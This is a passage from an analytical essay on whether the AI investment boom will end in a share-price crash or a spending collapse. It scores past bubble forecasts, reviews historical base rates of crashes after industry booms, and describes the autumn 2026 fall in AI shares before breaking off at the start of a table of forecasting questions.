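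| Shares will at best stagnate for ten years | S&P 500 no higher in December 2006 | Wrong: up about 90% |

Greenspan's reputation for foresight rests on the second reading, which could hardly fail because it allows any peak and any date. The third is closer to what an investor wants to know, but it came out right in 2009 only because of a crisis in housing and banking that had little to do with share prices in 1996. Even at the 2009 low, someone who had bought on the day of the speech and reinvested the dividends was about 12% ahead, though behind after inflation.

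The last reading is Shiller's own, which Clarke, a finance blogger, traced to a newspaper article of 25 November 1996. The article reported that Shiller expected the market to be stagnant for a decade at best. Clarke calculates that shares rose 90% over the decade, or 6.6% a year, compared with a long-run average of 9.55%. He concludes that Shiller missed the bubble entirely, but that high prices did foreshadow lower returns, as most finance professors would have expected. The 6.6% seems to leave out dividends. With them, the return was about 8.4% a year, so the shortfall was smaller than Clarke thought.

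Shiller's preferred measure, the CAPE ratio, compares share prices with average earnings over the previous ten years, after inflation. Endowus cites a finding by the economist Jeremy Siegel that the ratio signalled overvaluation in 416 of the 422 months between 1981 and 2015. A signal that is present 98.6% of the time is no help in deciding when to sell. Shiller's defenders could answer that how high the ratio is matters more than whether it is above average, and that by early 2000 the US ratio was at a record high. Grotteria and colleagues defend journalists in the same way.

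### Grantham and Burry

Jeremy Grantham co-founded the investment firm GMO and has been calling bubbles since the 1980s. By his own account, the firm sold its Japanese shares in 1987 and began selling American ones in late 1997, both times more than two years too early. Clients took away about half of the business he managed this way before the crash proved him right.

He has also timed some calls very well. In March 2009, within days of the market's low, he urged frightened investors to start buying shares again. But in 2014 he guessed that a bubble would burst around the 2016 presidential election or soon after, and the S&P 500 rose by about a fifth in the year after that election. In January 2021 he called the market an epic bubble and guessed that it would last until early summer at the latest, but it lasted until January 2022. He warned again that month, less than three weeks after the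 peak, and suggested that the index would fall to about 2,500, a drop of nearly half from the peak. It fell to 3,577, a drop of 25%, and then recovered. So he was right about the direction and almost exactly right about the timing of that fall, but he overestimated its size.

The investor Michael Burry began buying insurance against defaults on American mortgage bonds in 2005, about two years before the bonds collapsed. Some of his investors tried to withdraw their money in the meantime. Endowus notes that he has since wrongly predicted at least two recessions. In June 2021 he wrote that markets were in the greatest speculative bubble of all time. On 31 January 2023 he posted one word, "Sell." The S&P 500 fell about 5% by mid-March, then rose and ended the year 17% above its level on the day of the post. At the end of March Burry wrote that he had been wrong to say sell.

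The table compares three of these calls, counting as a peak the last high before the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%.

| Call | S&P 500 at the call | Lead time to the peak | Rise before the peak | Low after the peak, compared with the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan, December 1996 | 744 | 39 months | +105% | +4% |
| Grantham, January 2021 | 3,727 | 12 months | +29% | −4% |
| Burry, June 2021 | about 4,250 | 7 months | +13% | −16% |

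A large fall eventually followed all three calls, so the table gives a sense of the delays but not of how often such calls come true. GMO (2026) wrote in January that AI appeared to be moving "both rapidly and powerfully" through the pattern of railways, electricity, radio and the internet, in which euphoria led to overinvestment and then a severe market decline. GMO gave no date. The peak would come in January 2027 with the lead time of Grantham's 2021 call, and in May 2029 with Greenspan's.

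Burry has also bet against AI. In November 2025 his fund disclosed options that would gain value if shares in Nvidia or the software company Palantir fell. A year later Nvidia's shares were about 48% below their peak, according to 中财网. That peak came after he made the bet, so the fall doesn't show that the bet made money. The result depends on the price at which he bet and when the options expired.

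### The tech bubble that didn't burst

Many well-informed people can be early or wrong at the same time. In April 2017 the economist Noah Smith reviewed six years of warnings about technology startups in Bloomberg View. In 2011 the billionaire Mark Cuban, who had made much of his fortune in the dot-com bubble, compared startup investing to a Ponzi scheme, and *The Economist* warned that irrational exuberance had returned. The technology writer Farhad Manjoo warned of a bubble in 2013, as did two more journalists in 2014 and others in 2015. Startup funding fell in 2016, and the blood-testing company Theranos collapsed, but there had been no bust like that of the early 2000s by the time Smith wrote.

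Smith chose his examples because they had failed, so they don't give a failure rate. His explanation draws on research by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel, which found that people who live through poor stock market returns early in life take fewer risks later. People who remember the 1990s may likewise see a second dot-com bubble in any boom that feels similar. They may be right, or they may miss how the new boom differs.

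He also thinks that society needs people who warn of bubbles, because their warnings may discourage investors from joining in. If he's right, a warning that worked would look exactly like a false alarm to anyone keeping score. It seems hard to measure how often this happens, and a forecaster who uses it as an excuse after every miss deserves little sympathy.

### Why a hit proves little

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that if all you know about someone is that they correctly predicted an extreme event, you should often think worse of their judgment.

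Good forecasters know that their information is unreliable, so they seldom stray far from the base rate. Overconfident forecasters trust weak evidence and often make extreme forecasts, so they tend to be the majority of those who correctly predict an extreme event. Denrell and Fang tested this on the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of about fifty economists between 2002 and 2005, counting anything at least 20% above or below the average forecast as extreme. The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst record overall.

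Another invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a crash comes in one year out of ten. A careful forecaster gives a 10% chance in each of the nine years without a crash and, with a little insight, 30% in the crash year. An alarmist gives 90% every year. In the crash year, the alarmist gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.49, and the press attention. Over all ten years, the careful forecaster averages 0.058 and the alarmist 0.73.

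A forecaster who makes few extreme forecasts and gets most of them right is probably very good. Denrell and Fang's result applies when you don't know how many extreme forecasts the person made, which is usually the case after a crash.

The best-known list of people who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis has this difficulty. In *No One Saw This Coming* (2009), Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, identified twelve, including Shiller, Nouriel Roubini, Steve Keen, Wynne Godley and the broker Peter Schiff. Each prediction had to be public and include some indication of timing, and its author had to explain the reasoning and connect the trouble in property to a wider recession. Bezemer thought luck was an unlikely explanation because many of the twelve reasoned in a similar way, by tracking debts and flows of money through the economy.

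But Bezemer already knew about the crisis when he searched for people who had predicted it. If 1,200 people were publishing views on the economy, and each had a 1% chance of meeting his criteria by luck, he would have found about twelve. To test the method of tracking debt, someone would need to find everyone who used it, including in countries and years without a crisis, and count the false alarms.

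Keen predicted that Australian house prices would fall by 40% and bet on it with Rory Robertson, a bank economist. Prices dipped and recovered. Keen lost the bet and, in April 2010, walked more than 200 kilometres from Canberra to Mount Kosciuszko as the forfeit. Anyone relying on him should count both this failed forecast and his warning about 2008. The signals before 2008 were also less clear than they look now. Endowus mentions a Boston Federal Reserve study which found that economists looking at the same housing data in the mid-2000s had reached opposite conclusions.

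### Sealed forecasts

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich who studies crashes, started the Financial Bubble Experiment in November 2009 to avoid choosing forecasts after the event by sealing them beforehand. According to his theory, the price of an asset in a bubble grows faster and faster because investors copy one another, and swings up and down at shorter and shorter intervals as the bubble nears its end. Fitting a curve with these features to past prices gives a range of likely dates for the bubble's end.

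His team wrote down its forecasts and published only a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single letter. Six months later it released the document. Readers could then check that the team had not edited or dropped a forecast, and the secrecy had kept the forecasts from moving the markets. The first round covered Brazilian shares, gold, cotton and an index of corporate bonds. Later rounds covered seven assets and then 27.

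The first round of sealed forecasts had mixed results, which were hard to grade. In Sornette's theory a bubble can end in a crash, a slow decline or a plateau, so the forecasts set no minimum fall. Gold peaked in early December 2009 and lost about 13% by February, which looks like a success, but it passed its old peak in May 2010 and by September 2011 was more than 50% above it. The cotton forecast failed more clearly, as the price almost tripled between the end of 2009 and March 2011.

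Sealing the forecasts solved the problem of selective memory, but they still needed a threshold for counting as correct. Forecasters of an AI bust could easily copy the method. Few have any reason to, since they can expect to be judged less harshly if they publish vague warnings.

### One great hit against many misses

The economist Scott Sumner, who believes that bubbles don't exist, argued on the website Econlib in August 2023 that counting hits and misses is the wrong approach. His colleague Tyler Cowen had called Bitcoin a bubble ten years earlier, when it cost $30. Sumner imagined that Cowen had also called 99 other assets bubbles and that all 99 had gone to zero. Cowen would have been right 99 times out of 100, but an investor who ignored him and put $30 into each of the 100 assets would have turned $3,000 into nearly $30,000, because of Bitcoin alone. Sumner concluded that Cowen's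 99 correct calls would have been worse than useless to an investor.

Pessimists can be defended with the same argument. Suppose someone pays $1 every year for an option that returns $15 if the market crashes. If a crash comes once in ten years, that person spends $10 and gets back $15, despite being wrong in nine of the ten years. A reader of Sumner's post suggested that Burry's one enormous gain might outweigh everything else. Sumner replied that he hadn't followed Burry, but that John Paulson, who also got rich from the housing crash, had done poorly afterwards, which suggested luck. He would change his mind about bubbles if funds that invested on bubble theories consistently beat the market.

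Another reader objected that Sumner's example works only if all 100 assets are like Bitcoin, with a small chance of rising a thousandfold, and nobody knows in advance which assets those are. If most of the 100 had been ordinary investments, such as property in a large city, and the only one resembling Bitcoin had been a poor imitation, Cowen's advice would have saved the investor from losing almost everything.

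Sumner is right that payoffs matter. Even if people who say that most AI companies will fail are right, an investor who owned all of them could do very well. But a profit on a famous trade like Burry's shows only that the bet was cheap enough, not that the investor knew how likely the event was. The buyer of the $15 option makes the same profit whether they think the yearly chance of a crash is 10% or 90%, so distinguishing those beliefs requires a probability score.

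### When almost everyone expected too little

Most of the failed forecasts on record so far are pessimistic ones, partly because people keep lists of failed predictions of doom. Optimists have been wrong too, including those who saw no danger in 2000 or 2007. In the past two years, however, most of the errors about AI have been too pessimistic. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

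The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

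These errors are as serious as Greenspan's 105%. They count heavily against pessimists who expected a bust because the models would stop improving or because nobody would pay for them, since both expectations have held up poorly over the past eighteen months. The revenue figure matters most because it bears directly on whether companies have overinvested.

The forecasts Todd scored were about AI abilities and revenue, so they can't be used to judge forecasts of a share-price crash or a spending collapse. Investors can overpay for a company even when its revenue is growing faster than anyone predicted, as many did with internet companies in the 1990s. The forecasts also all cover one period of one boom, so a single surprise in AI progress could have made them all too low. A dozen such forecasts therefore count as much less than a dozen separate tests.

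Denrell and Fang's warning also applies to the most accurate forecasters. Company leaders came closest, but they predict fast progress every year and have a commercial interest in doing so. They were bound to look good in a period of very fast progress. To find out whether they have better judgment than the superforecasters, we would need their forecasts from a period when AI disappointed people, such as the years when IBM was promoting Watson to hospitals.

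## How often booms end in a crash or a spending collapse

One way to estimate the chance of an AI bust is to count how many past booms ended badly. Economists have done this for national stock markets, industries, single companies and inventions, and the share they found ranges from about 4% to 80%. Much of this variation comes from how they defined a boom and a crash, so anyone who uses one of these figures also has to use its definitions.

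### Whole markets

Goetzmann studied about forty national stock markets between 1900 and 2014, including some that wars or revolutions closed. He counted a boom when a market at least doubled in a calendar year, and a crash when it then lost at least half its value. After three of the 72 booms (4.2%), the market crashed in the following year, about twice the normal rate. The three were Austria in the 1920s, Argentina in the 1970s and Poland in the 1990s, none of which much resembles the United States in 2026. Five years after a boom, 15% of the markets were below half their level at the end of the boom, compared with a normal rate of 6%, but 27% had at least doubled again.

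Large, rich markets rarely double in one year, so he also counted markets that doubled over three years, which adds the American booms of the 1920s and 1990s. He found 460 such booms, many of them overlapping. The market halved in the year after 4.6% of them. After 10.4%, it was below half its end-of-boom level five years later.

Small choices can change these rates a lot. In a draft from a month earlier, Goetzmann measured returns after inflation and found 58 cases where a market doubled in a year. In four of them, the market halved the next year. That rate is 6.9% instead of 4.2%, because the draft counted one more crash and fourteen fewer booms.

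*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) uses a monthly price index of 100 large companies. It finds 394 months in which the index had risen by at least 50% over the previous three years. The index later gave back the whole gain, which takes a fall of a third, within one year in 23 cases, within three years in 27 and within five years in 50. In 144 cases, it rose by another 50% within five years.

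The pattern is less comforting after bigger booms. In 65 of the months, the index had doubled over the previous three years. Within five years it gave back the whole gain in ten cases and doubled again in seven. But these months overlap, so those cases may reflect only one or two episodes. The paper describes odds calculated from such counts as "anecdote, not evidence".

### Single industries

The AI boom is concentrated in a few industries, and industries crash more often than whole markets. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's doubt that anyone can predict the end of a bubble. They divided American shares into 48 industries and looked for run-ups from 1926 to 2014. They counted a run-up when an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years, beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points over those two years, and risen by at least 50% over five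 years. The five-year condition excludes most recoveries from a slump. They defined a crash as a drawdown (a fall from the highest previous value) of at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash. The table shows how the share that crashed changes with the size of the run-up, and gives the same figures for industries in other countries between 1987 and 2012.

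| Rise over two years, at least | US run-ups | Crashed | Run-ups elsewhere | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |

The same data provide a base rate for forecasts of further large gains. After an American industry's stocks had doubled, they beat Treasury bills by 40% or more over the next two years in only 18% of cases. After a rise of 150%, they did so in 13% of cases.

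In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked an average of six months after the industry first qualified, and rose another 30% on average before then. Computer hardware stocks qualified in March 1999 and more than doubled again over the next 17 months before they fell by 68%. The falls were usually abrupt, and in 17 of the 21 cases the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

Prices in the run-ups that crashed were more likely to have accelerated, meaning they rose faster in the second year than in the first. These run-ups were also more likely to have increasingly volatile shares, larger gains among younger companies than older ones, and a whole market that was expensive by Shiller's CAPE ratio. About 34% of companies in the industries that crashed had issued a substantial amount of new stock in the past year, compared with 22% in the industries that didn't.

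Neither trading volume nor sales growth distinguished the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. Sales had grown quickly in most of the 40 run-ups, including those that crashed, so the AI revenue that optimists often cite does not rule out a crash.

Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven features, enough that one or two could look important by luck. Under the strictest correction they discuss, none passes in the American data, though acceleration comes very close. Four pass comfortably in the data from other countries, but many of those run-ups were part of the same worldwide booms.

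Goetzmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on American data from 1871 to 1938 and extended the modern series to 2024. Prices again levelled off, on average, after a run-up. Greenwood and colleagues had found that a boom raises the probability of a crash but not of another boom. Goetzmann and colleagues, who looked at industries whose prices had doubled in one year, found that it raises both, because booming industries are volatile. If they are right, a forecaster who raises the probability of a crash in AI shares should also raise the probability of another large gain.

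### Why 4% and 53% can both be right

Goetzmann's finding that 4% of booms ended in a halving is compatible with Greenwood and colleagues' finding that 53% ended in a crash, because they measured different things. Goetzmann compared a market's level at the end of the boom with its level one or five years later. Greenwood and colleagues counted a fall from any later peak, even if the price never dropped far below its level when the industry first qualified as a boom.

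Software stocks qualified as a boom in March 1999, rose another 59% and then fell 60% from their peak, so Greenwood and colleagues counted a crash. Two years after qualifying, they were 36% below their March 1999 level, so a definition that requires prices to halve over those two years would not count one.

Their paper lists the returns for all 40 run-ups, so one can apply Goetzmann's test to their industries. After one year, only two had halved (steel in 2000 and coal in 2008), or 5%, close to his 4.2%. After two years, eight had halved, or 20%. So most of the apparent disagreement comes from the definition of a crash. The difference between industries and markets probably matters too, since gains in one industry can offset losses in another.

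According to the same paper, Fama can be right about average returns even though crashes are partly predictable. Over two years, the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the 19 others gained 46%. The average over all 40 was about zero, but few industries ended near it. Two people could therefore hold the same forecast for AI shares even if one describes it as an average return of zero and the other as an even chance of a crash.

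Anyone writing a question has to choose among these measures. Elm Wealth's *How Likely is a Stock Market Crash* (2025) asked readers for the chance that the American market would drop at least 30% from its starting level at any time in the next twelve months. This is stricter than counting a 30% fall from any later peak, because shares that rise 50% and then fall 40% are only 10% below where they started. It is looser than Goetzmann's test in one respect, because a brief fall counts even if prices recover by the end of the year.

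### How many separate booms there were

Some of the 40 run-ups were part of the same boom, so they are not independent tests. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all qualified as run-ups in 1928 or 1929 and crashed together. Five of the 21 crashes belong to the boom of 1999 and 2000. Greenwood and colleagues adjust their statistics for this overlap, but they still count each industry separately in the 53% figure.

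Grouping the 40 run-ups roughly by date gives about 18 booms, and at least one industry crashed in eight of them. This lowers the crash rate from 53% to 44%. With only 18 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 66%, and grouping the dates differently would change the result slightly. The 80% rate for the steepest run-ups is even less certain, because it is based on 15 industries and fewer separate booms.

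### Single companies and inventions

Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School and Robin Greenwood studied individual American shares between 1980 and 2023 in a 2025 working paper, *Bubble Beliefs*. According to Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, they included shares whose price had more than doubled in a matter of months, was over five times the company's sales or book value per share, and then fell by at least half within 24 months. About three quarters of these shares had halved within a year of their peak.

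This sample includes only shares that crashed, so it shows how long the fall takes but not how often booms end in a crash. In a further test, reported in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026), the chance that a share would halve rose from 67% to 75% when analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were one standard deviation higher. That implies a base rate of about two thirds for single shares after an extreme run-up, which is higher than the rate for industries that had only doubled.

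Powell also reports that fewer than 10% of press articles about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and concludes that a lack of warnings is a danger sign. The main sample can't support this, because it contains only shares that crashed. Perhaps journalists were just as quiet about shares that kept rising. But for whole markets, the study of *The Economist* found more warnings during bubbles than in normal months.

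Bubbles are also common after major innovations. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu et al., 2018) tested the share prices of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000, and found a bubble, meaning a rapid rise and a later decline, in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when it made other products more valuable, and when the public had heard more about it, all of which apply to AI.

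Investors who held the shares from the start of the bubble to its end still did better than the market. So a bubble in this sense can leave its early shareholders richer, and it needn't involve a fall of 40% or any other fixed size. In INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), Alina Sorescu criticises earlier work for identifying bubbles by hindsight instead of statistical tests. The tests are an improvement, but hindsight may still have affected the list of innovations, because people remember the ones that succeeded.

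### What happened to spending

None of these studies measured capex, and there seems to be no comparable list of spending booms. Forecasters mostly rely on a few famous cases. The table gives approximate figures for three. The railway spending data come from the economic historian B. R. Mitchell, the telecoms spending data from the trade association USTelecom, and the oil rig counts from the oil-services company Baker Hughes.

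| | British railways | US telecoms | US shale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-price peak | August 1845 | March 2000 | June 2014 |
| Fall in shares | about 65%, by 1850 | 78%, by October 2002 (Nasdaq) | about 70%, by January 2016 |
| Spending peak | 1847: £44 million | 2000: $118 billion | October 2014: 1,609 oil rigs |
| Spending trough | early 1850s: £10 million | 2003: $57 billion | May 2016: 316 oil rigs |
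| Fall in spending | about 75% | about 50% | 80% in rigs, about 60% in dollars |
| Time from share-price peak to spending peak | about two years | under a year | about four months |

The measured fall in shale spending is smaller than the fall in the rig count, partly because comparing spending over whole years, 2014 and 2016, smooths out the extremes.

Spending peaked after share prices in all three cases, but the delay ranged from a few months to two years. Much of the difference depends on how easily companies could stop spending. British railway investors paid only a deposit when they subscribed for a share, and the company could legally demand the rest as construction went on. Parliament also approved more new lines in 1846 than in any other year, after share prices had already started to fall. Investors therefore kept paying for construction long after they had lost confidence in the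 boom.

American telecoms companies depended on investors to buy their bonds and new shares. When investors stopped buying, the companies had to cut spending, and Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Shale producers could stop faster than telecoms companies because a well takes only weeks to drill. Drilling more wells no longer made sense after the oil price fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016.

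The $3 trillion in AI commitments resembles the railway investors' obligation to keep paying, and Oracle depends on lenders much as the telecoms companies did. Once existing contracts run out, a chip order may be almost as easy to cut as a shale drilling programme. But the largest AI spenders have very profitable older businesses, which most telecoms and shale companies lacked.

British railway share prices had just peaked in August 1845, and railway spending later fell by three quarters. But a question asked that month about whether spending would collapse within two years would have resolved no. The same question about shale, asked in June 2014, would have resolved yes. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict that a spending collapse will follow a share-price crash and still get a question with a two-year deadline wrong.

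A base rate would also have to include booms that didn't collapse. American mobile companies spent heavily on 4G networks in the early 2010s, and their capex then dropped by roughly a quarter over about four years before rising again. Spending on cloud data centres grew through most of the 2010s without collapsing. Adding these two changes the rate from three collapses in three booms to three in five. Someone looking for booms that levelled off could probably find another ten.

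### Choosing a starting point for AI

The probability of an AI crash within two years depends heavily on which past cases a forecaster treats as comparable. Here are three options.

| Comparable cases | What counts as a crash | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|
| US market after a rise of at least 50% in three years | the index gives back the whole gain | 6–7% |
| US industries after a rise of at least 50%, 100% or 150% in two years | a drawdown of at least 40% | 20%, 53% or 80% |
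| Major innovations | a bubble in the companies' shares | perhaps 15% |

The first row applies to the S&P 500, which at its peak in October 2026 had risen by more than half in three years. The range comes from Goetzmann and colleagues' counts at one and three years. State Street Associates, a research group at the bank State Street, got a higher number using a different method that draws on Greenwood's work. In June 2024 it put the chance of a 40% fall in the American market within two years at 18%, and its average forecast over the previous five years was 26%, according to investingLive's *Probability of a US stock market crash is below-average* (2024).

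No fall that large happened in the two years after any of those forecasts. The forecasts may have been too high, but this record isn't enough to show it, because the two-year periods overlap and only about three separate ones fit between mid-2019 and mid-2026. If the true chance of a crash was 26% in each period, all three would pass without one about 41% of the time (0.74³).

The second row is the closest match for a question about AI shares, but it isn't clear which threshold to use, because AI isn't an industry in Greenwood and colleagues' classification. It spans chips, hardware, software and electrical equipment, as the dot-com boom did. Nvidia alone shows a much steeper rise than the whole group, so a forecaster can get 20% or 80% largely by choosing which companies to count. Forecasters should fix the list of companies first, then weight them by market value and calculate the rise.

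The starting date also matters, because Greenwood and colleagues count two years from when an industry first qualifies. If AI shares first qualified in 2024, that period is already over, and the 53% does not directly apply to 2027 or 2028. Nvidia's fall of 48% by November 2026 would also pass the 40% threshold if it applied to single companies as well as industries. A forecaster who starts in December 2026 therefore has to say whether an earlier fall counts.

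The third row needs an extra assumption because Sorescu and colleagues set no deadline for the decline. If 73% of such booms end in a decline, and the decline is equally likely to begin in any of the next ten years, about 15% would begin within two years. Someone who thinks the boom is already old would use a period shorter than ten years and get a higher figure.

A possible fourth group is countries where credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly for three years. Greenwood and other economists found that these countries had a 40% chance of a financial crisis in the next three years, against 7% in normal times, according to Harvard Magazine. Those were booms in borrowing by businesses or households across a whole economy, but most of the largest AI companies still pay for much of their capex out of their own earnings. AI would fit this group better if borrowing like Oracle's became typical.

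About 40% seems a reasonable starting probability for a drawdown of at least 40% in a broad group of AI shares within two years. This is slightly below the 44% from the regrouped booms because it is unclear whether the whole group of AI shares meets the 100% threshold. The probability could easily be 25% or 60%. A probability under 10% is easier to defend for a comparable fall in the S&P 500.

### How far current evidence can move the number

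Bayes' rule limits how far evidence about AI should move a forecaster away from the base rate. If a warning sign is twice as common in booms that end in a crash as in booms that end harmlessly, seeing it doubles the odds of a crash. A 50% chance (odds of one to one) becomes 67% (two to one).

Greenwood and colleagues published enough detail to estimate how much each of their warning signs changes the chance of a crash, assuming that each sign follows a bell curve. Before considering any sign, the chance is 53%. It rises to 69% for an industry whose acceleration is typical of those that crashed, and falls to 39% for one whose acceleration is typical of the others. New share issues are much less informative. An industry with as many as the typical crashed industry has a 56% chance of crashing. These estimates probably overstate how well the signs predict crashes, because they come from the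 same 40 run-ups that were used to find the signs.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) is the most thorough recent assessment of the current AI boom. It proposes five checks: which companies are exposed to AI, whether expected profits justify their share prices, whether prices are rising explosively, how much hype and share issuance there is, and whether capex can pay for itself. It concludes that, as of May 2026, AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

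One of Wang and Chen's measures, residual exuberance, is the logarithm of a share's price minus the logarithm of its estimated fundamental value. If a share costs $100 and an analyst thinks it is worth $80, the measure is about 0.22. An analyst who expects slightly faster profit growth might value the same $100 share at $110, which makes the measure about −0.10. Wang and Chen accept that a high reading doesn't prove a bubble, and they look for a reading that stays high and keeps rising while other warning signs appear.

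They are most worried about privately held developers of AI models, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They see more support for the largest listed suppliers, such as Nvidia, which had revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centres. They also cite a Goldman Sachs model in which annual AI capex grows from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031.

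This diagnosis is a mild reason to lower the probability of a share-price crash, because large listed companies dominate any index of AI shares. It is also a reason to raise the probability of a funding squeeze among private developers. But those developers are customers of the listed companies, so a squeeze may hurt the listed companies too. Sales growth didn't distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't, so Nvidia's revenue should count for less than its size suggests.

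Wang and Chen's diagnosis of "localized bubble dynamics" can't yet be converted into a probability. Someone would first have to apply all five tests to past booms, using only what people knew at the time, and count how often a crash followed that diagnosis. Until then, letting the diagnosis halve or double the odds gives it generous weight. That would change a starting probability of 6% to 3% or 11%, 20% to 11% or 33%, and 53% to 36% or 69%. The choice of comparable cases usually matters more than the diagnosis, so two forecasters who disagree about AI should check whether they chose different past cases.

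### From a share-price crash to a spending collapse

A spending collapse within two years should usually be less likely than a crash in AI shares, because it usually requires both a crash and a large fall in capex in that time. Given the 40% chance of a crash, if half of such crashes lead to a fall in capex of at least a third, and half of those falls reach that size within the two years, the chance of a collapse following a crash is 10%. A forecaster might add two or three percentage points for a collapse without a crash, which could happen if AI became so much cheaper to run that companies needed fewer chips.

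The 40% has some historical support, but the two 50% estimates are little more than guesses. If both were 30%, the result would be about 4%, and if both were 80%, it would be about 26%. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect markedly higher capex in 2027, which favours the lower end, since spending would then have to fall by a third during 2028. Anyone who puts the chance of a spending collapse by the end of 2028 at 50%, or at 1%, therefore needs strong evidence about AI in particular.

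## Existing questions and bets, tested on the share-price fall of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Several people had already written forecasting questions or made bets about an AI crash, each with its own rules, and the fall was the first serious test of most of them. Some outcomes depended on a few dollars in Nvidia's share price or on which words journalists used. One $25,000 bet was effectively over before the fall began.

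### From the October peak to 4 December

Nvidia's shares set a record on 6 October, and the Nasdaq 100 index peaked at 31,361 that month. Figures in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) imply that the index had already fallen about 10% by the end of October, when the big technology companies had reported their results. Shares fell sharply again on 5 November.

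The next large fall came on 20 November. *Did the AI Bubble Just Pop?* (Xplisset, 2026) reports that Nvidia had closed at $145.98 the day before and was trading at $129.01 by 3 p.m., a loss of 11.6%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned about a week earlier, and the board had said it did not intend to reinstate him. *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him on Monday 23 November under pressure from the White House. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, and the Nasdaq 100 rose by more than 6%.

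After two days of relief, the Nasdaq 100 fell by as much as 4.7% during trading on 25 November, to 20% below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market. 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), citing Bloomberg, put the loss in market value since the peak at more than $8.5 trillion. By 30 November the index had recovered to 27,065, about 14% below the peak and 7% up on the year.

On Friday 4 December, Nvidia announced that it could not file its quarterly report on time. Its shares fell 7.8%, to almost 45% below their record high. The S&P 500 fell 1.47% to 7,297, according to preliminary figures in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). This left the index only about 7% lower than in the second week of October. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years.

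### Competing explanations

Why shares fell matters for scoring, because some of the questions resolve yes only if AI itself caused the fall.

凤凰网 attributes the fall mainly to doubts about AI spending. Third-quarter results had shown negative free cash flow at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. Six chip companies accounted for over 60% of the fall in the Nasdaq 100. Investors had also hoped that Anthropic's stock market listing would attract new buyers, but its shares dropped below their $83 issue price on 24 November. On 4 December the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter, and shares in Oracle and in companies that rent out data centres fell.

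A second explanation is that investors may have expected new limits on building after several candidates who opposed new data centres won seats in the midterm elections on 3 November.

Nvidia's board opened an investigation on 8 November into whether relationships that Huang had not reported broke American law or company policy. According to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026), the company has told investors not to rely on its earlier conclusions about its financial controls, but said that weaknesses in those controls had not caused errors in its published accounts. A scandal like this could hit a company in any industry.

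Interest rates may have contributed too, since investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise them in December. But rates can't explain the fall on 4 December, because weak jobs figures that morning led traders to expect fewer rate increases in 2027, which would normally raise share prices.

The timing suggests that doubts about spending, rather than the Nvidia scandal, caused at least the first part of the fall. The Nasdaq 100 had lost about 10% before the election and the start of the Nvidia board's investigation, half of the 20% it had lost at its low on 25 November. Nvidia's shares accounted for about 23% of the index's fall up to that day, so if their price hadn't changed, the index would still have been about 15% below its peak. The scandal probably matters more for the S&P 500. Nvidia made up 8.38% of a large S&P 500 fund at the end of September, so a 45% fall in its price takes nearly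 four percentage points off the index, over half of the S&P's loss by 4 December.

Spending plans didn't fall with share prices. The October guidance still pointed to record spending in 2026 and, at Amazon and Alphabet, to even more in 2027.

### Six tests and their results

The best-known question is Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?*, which opened in November 2025 and resolves yes if at least three of six listed events happen. Three more come from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on questions that any user can write. Its *AI bubble pops in 2026?* and *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* depend partly on press coverage, while its *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* depends only on the price of one fund. All three Manifold questions follow large technology shares, and two name the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Tesla).

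The fifth is the question submitted to the RAND Forecasting Initiative in March 2025. The last is a real-money bet between an activist who signs as Remmelt and an experienced trader, Marcus Abramovitch. They published the terms on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025).

| Test | Resolves yes if | Deadline | Odds of yes | State on 4 December 2026 |
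|---|---|---|---|---|
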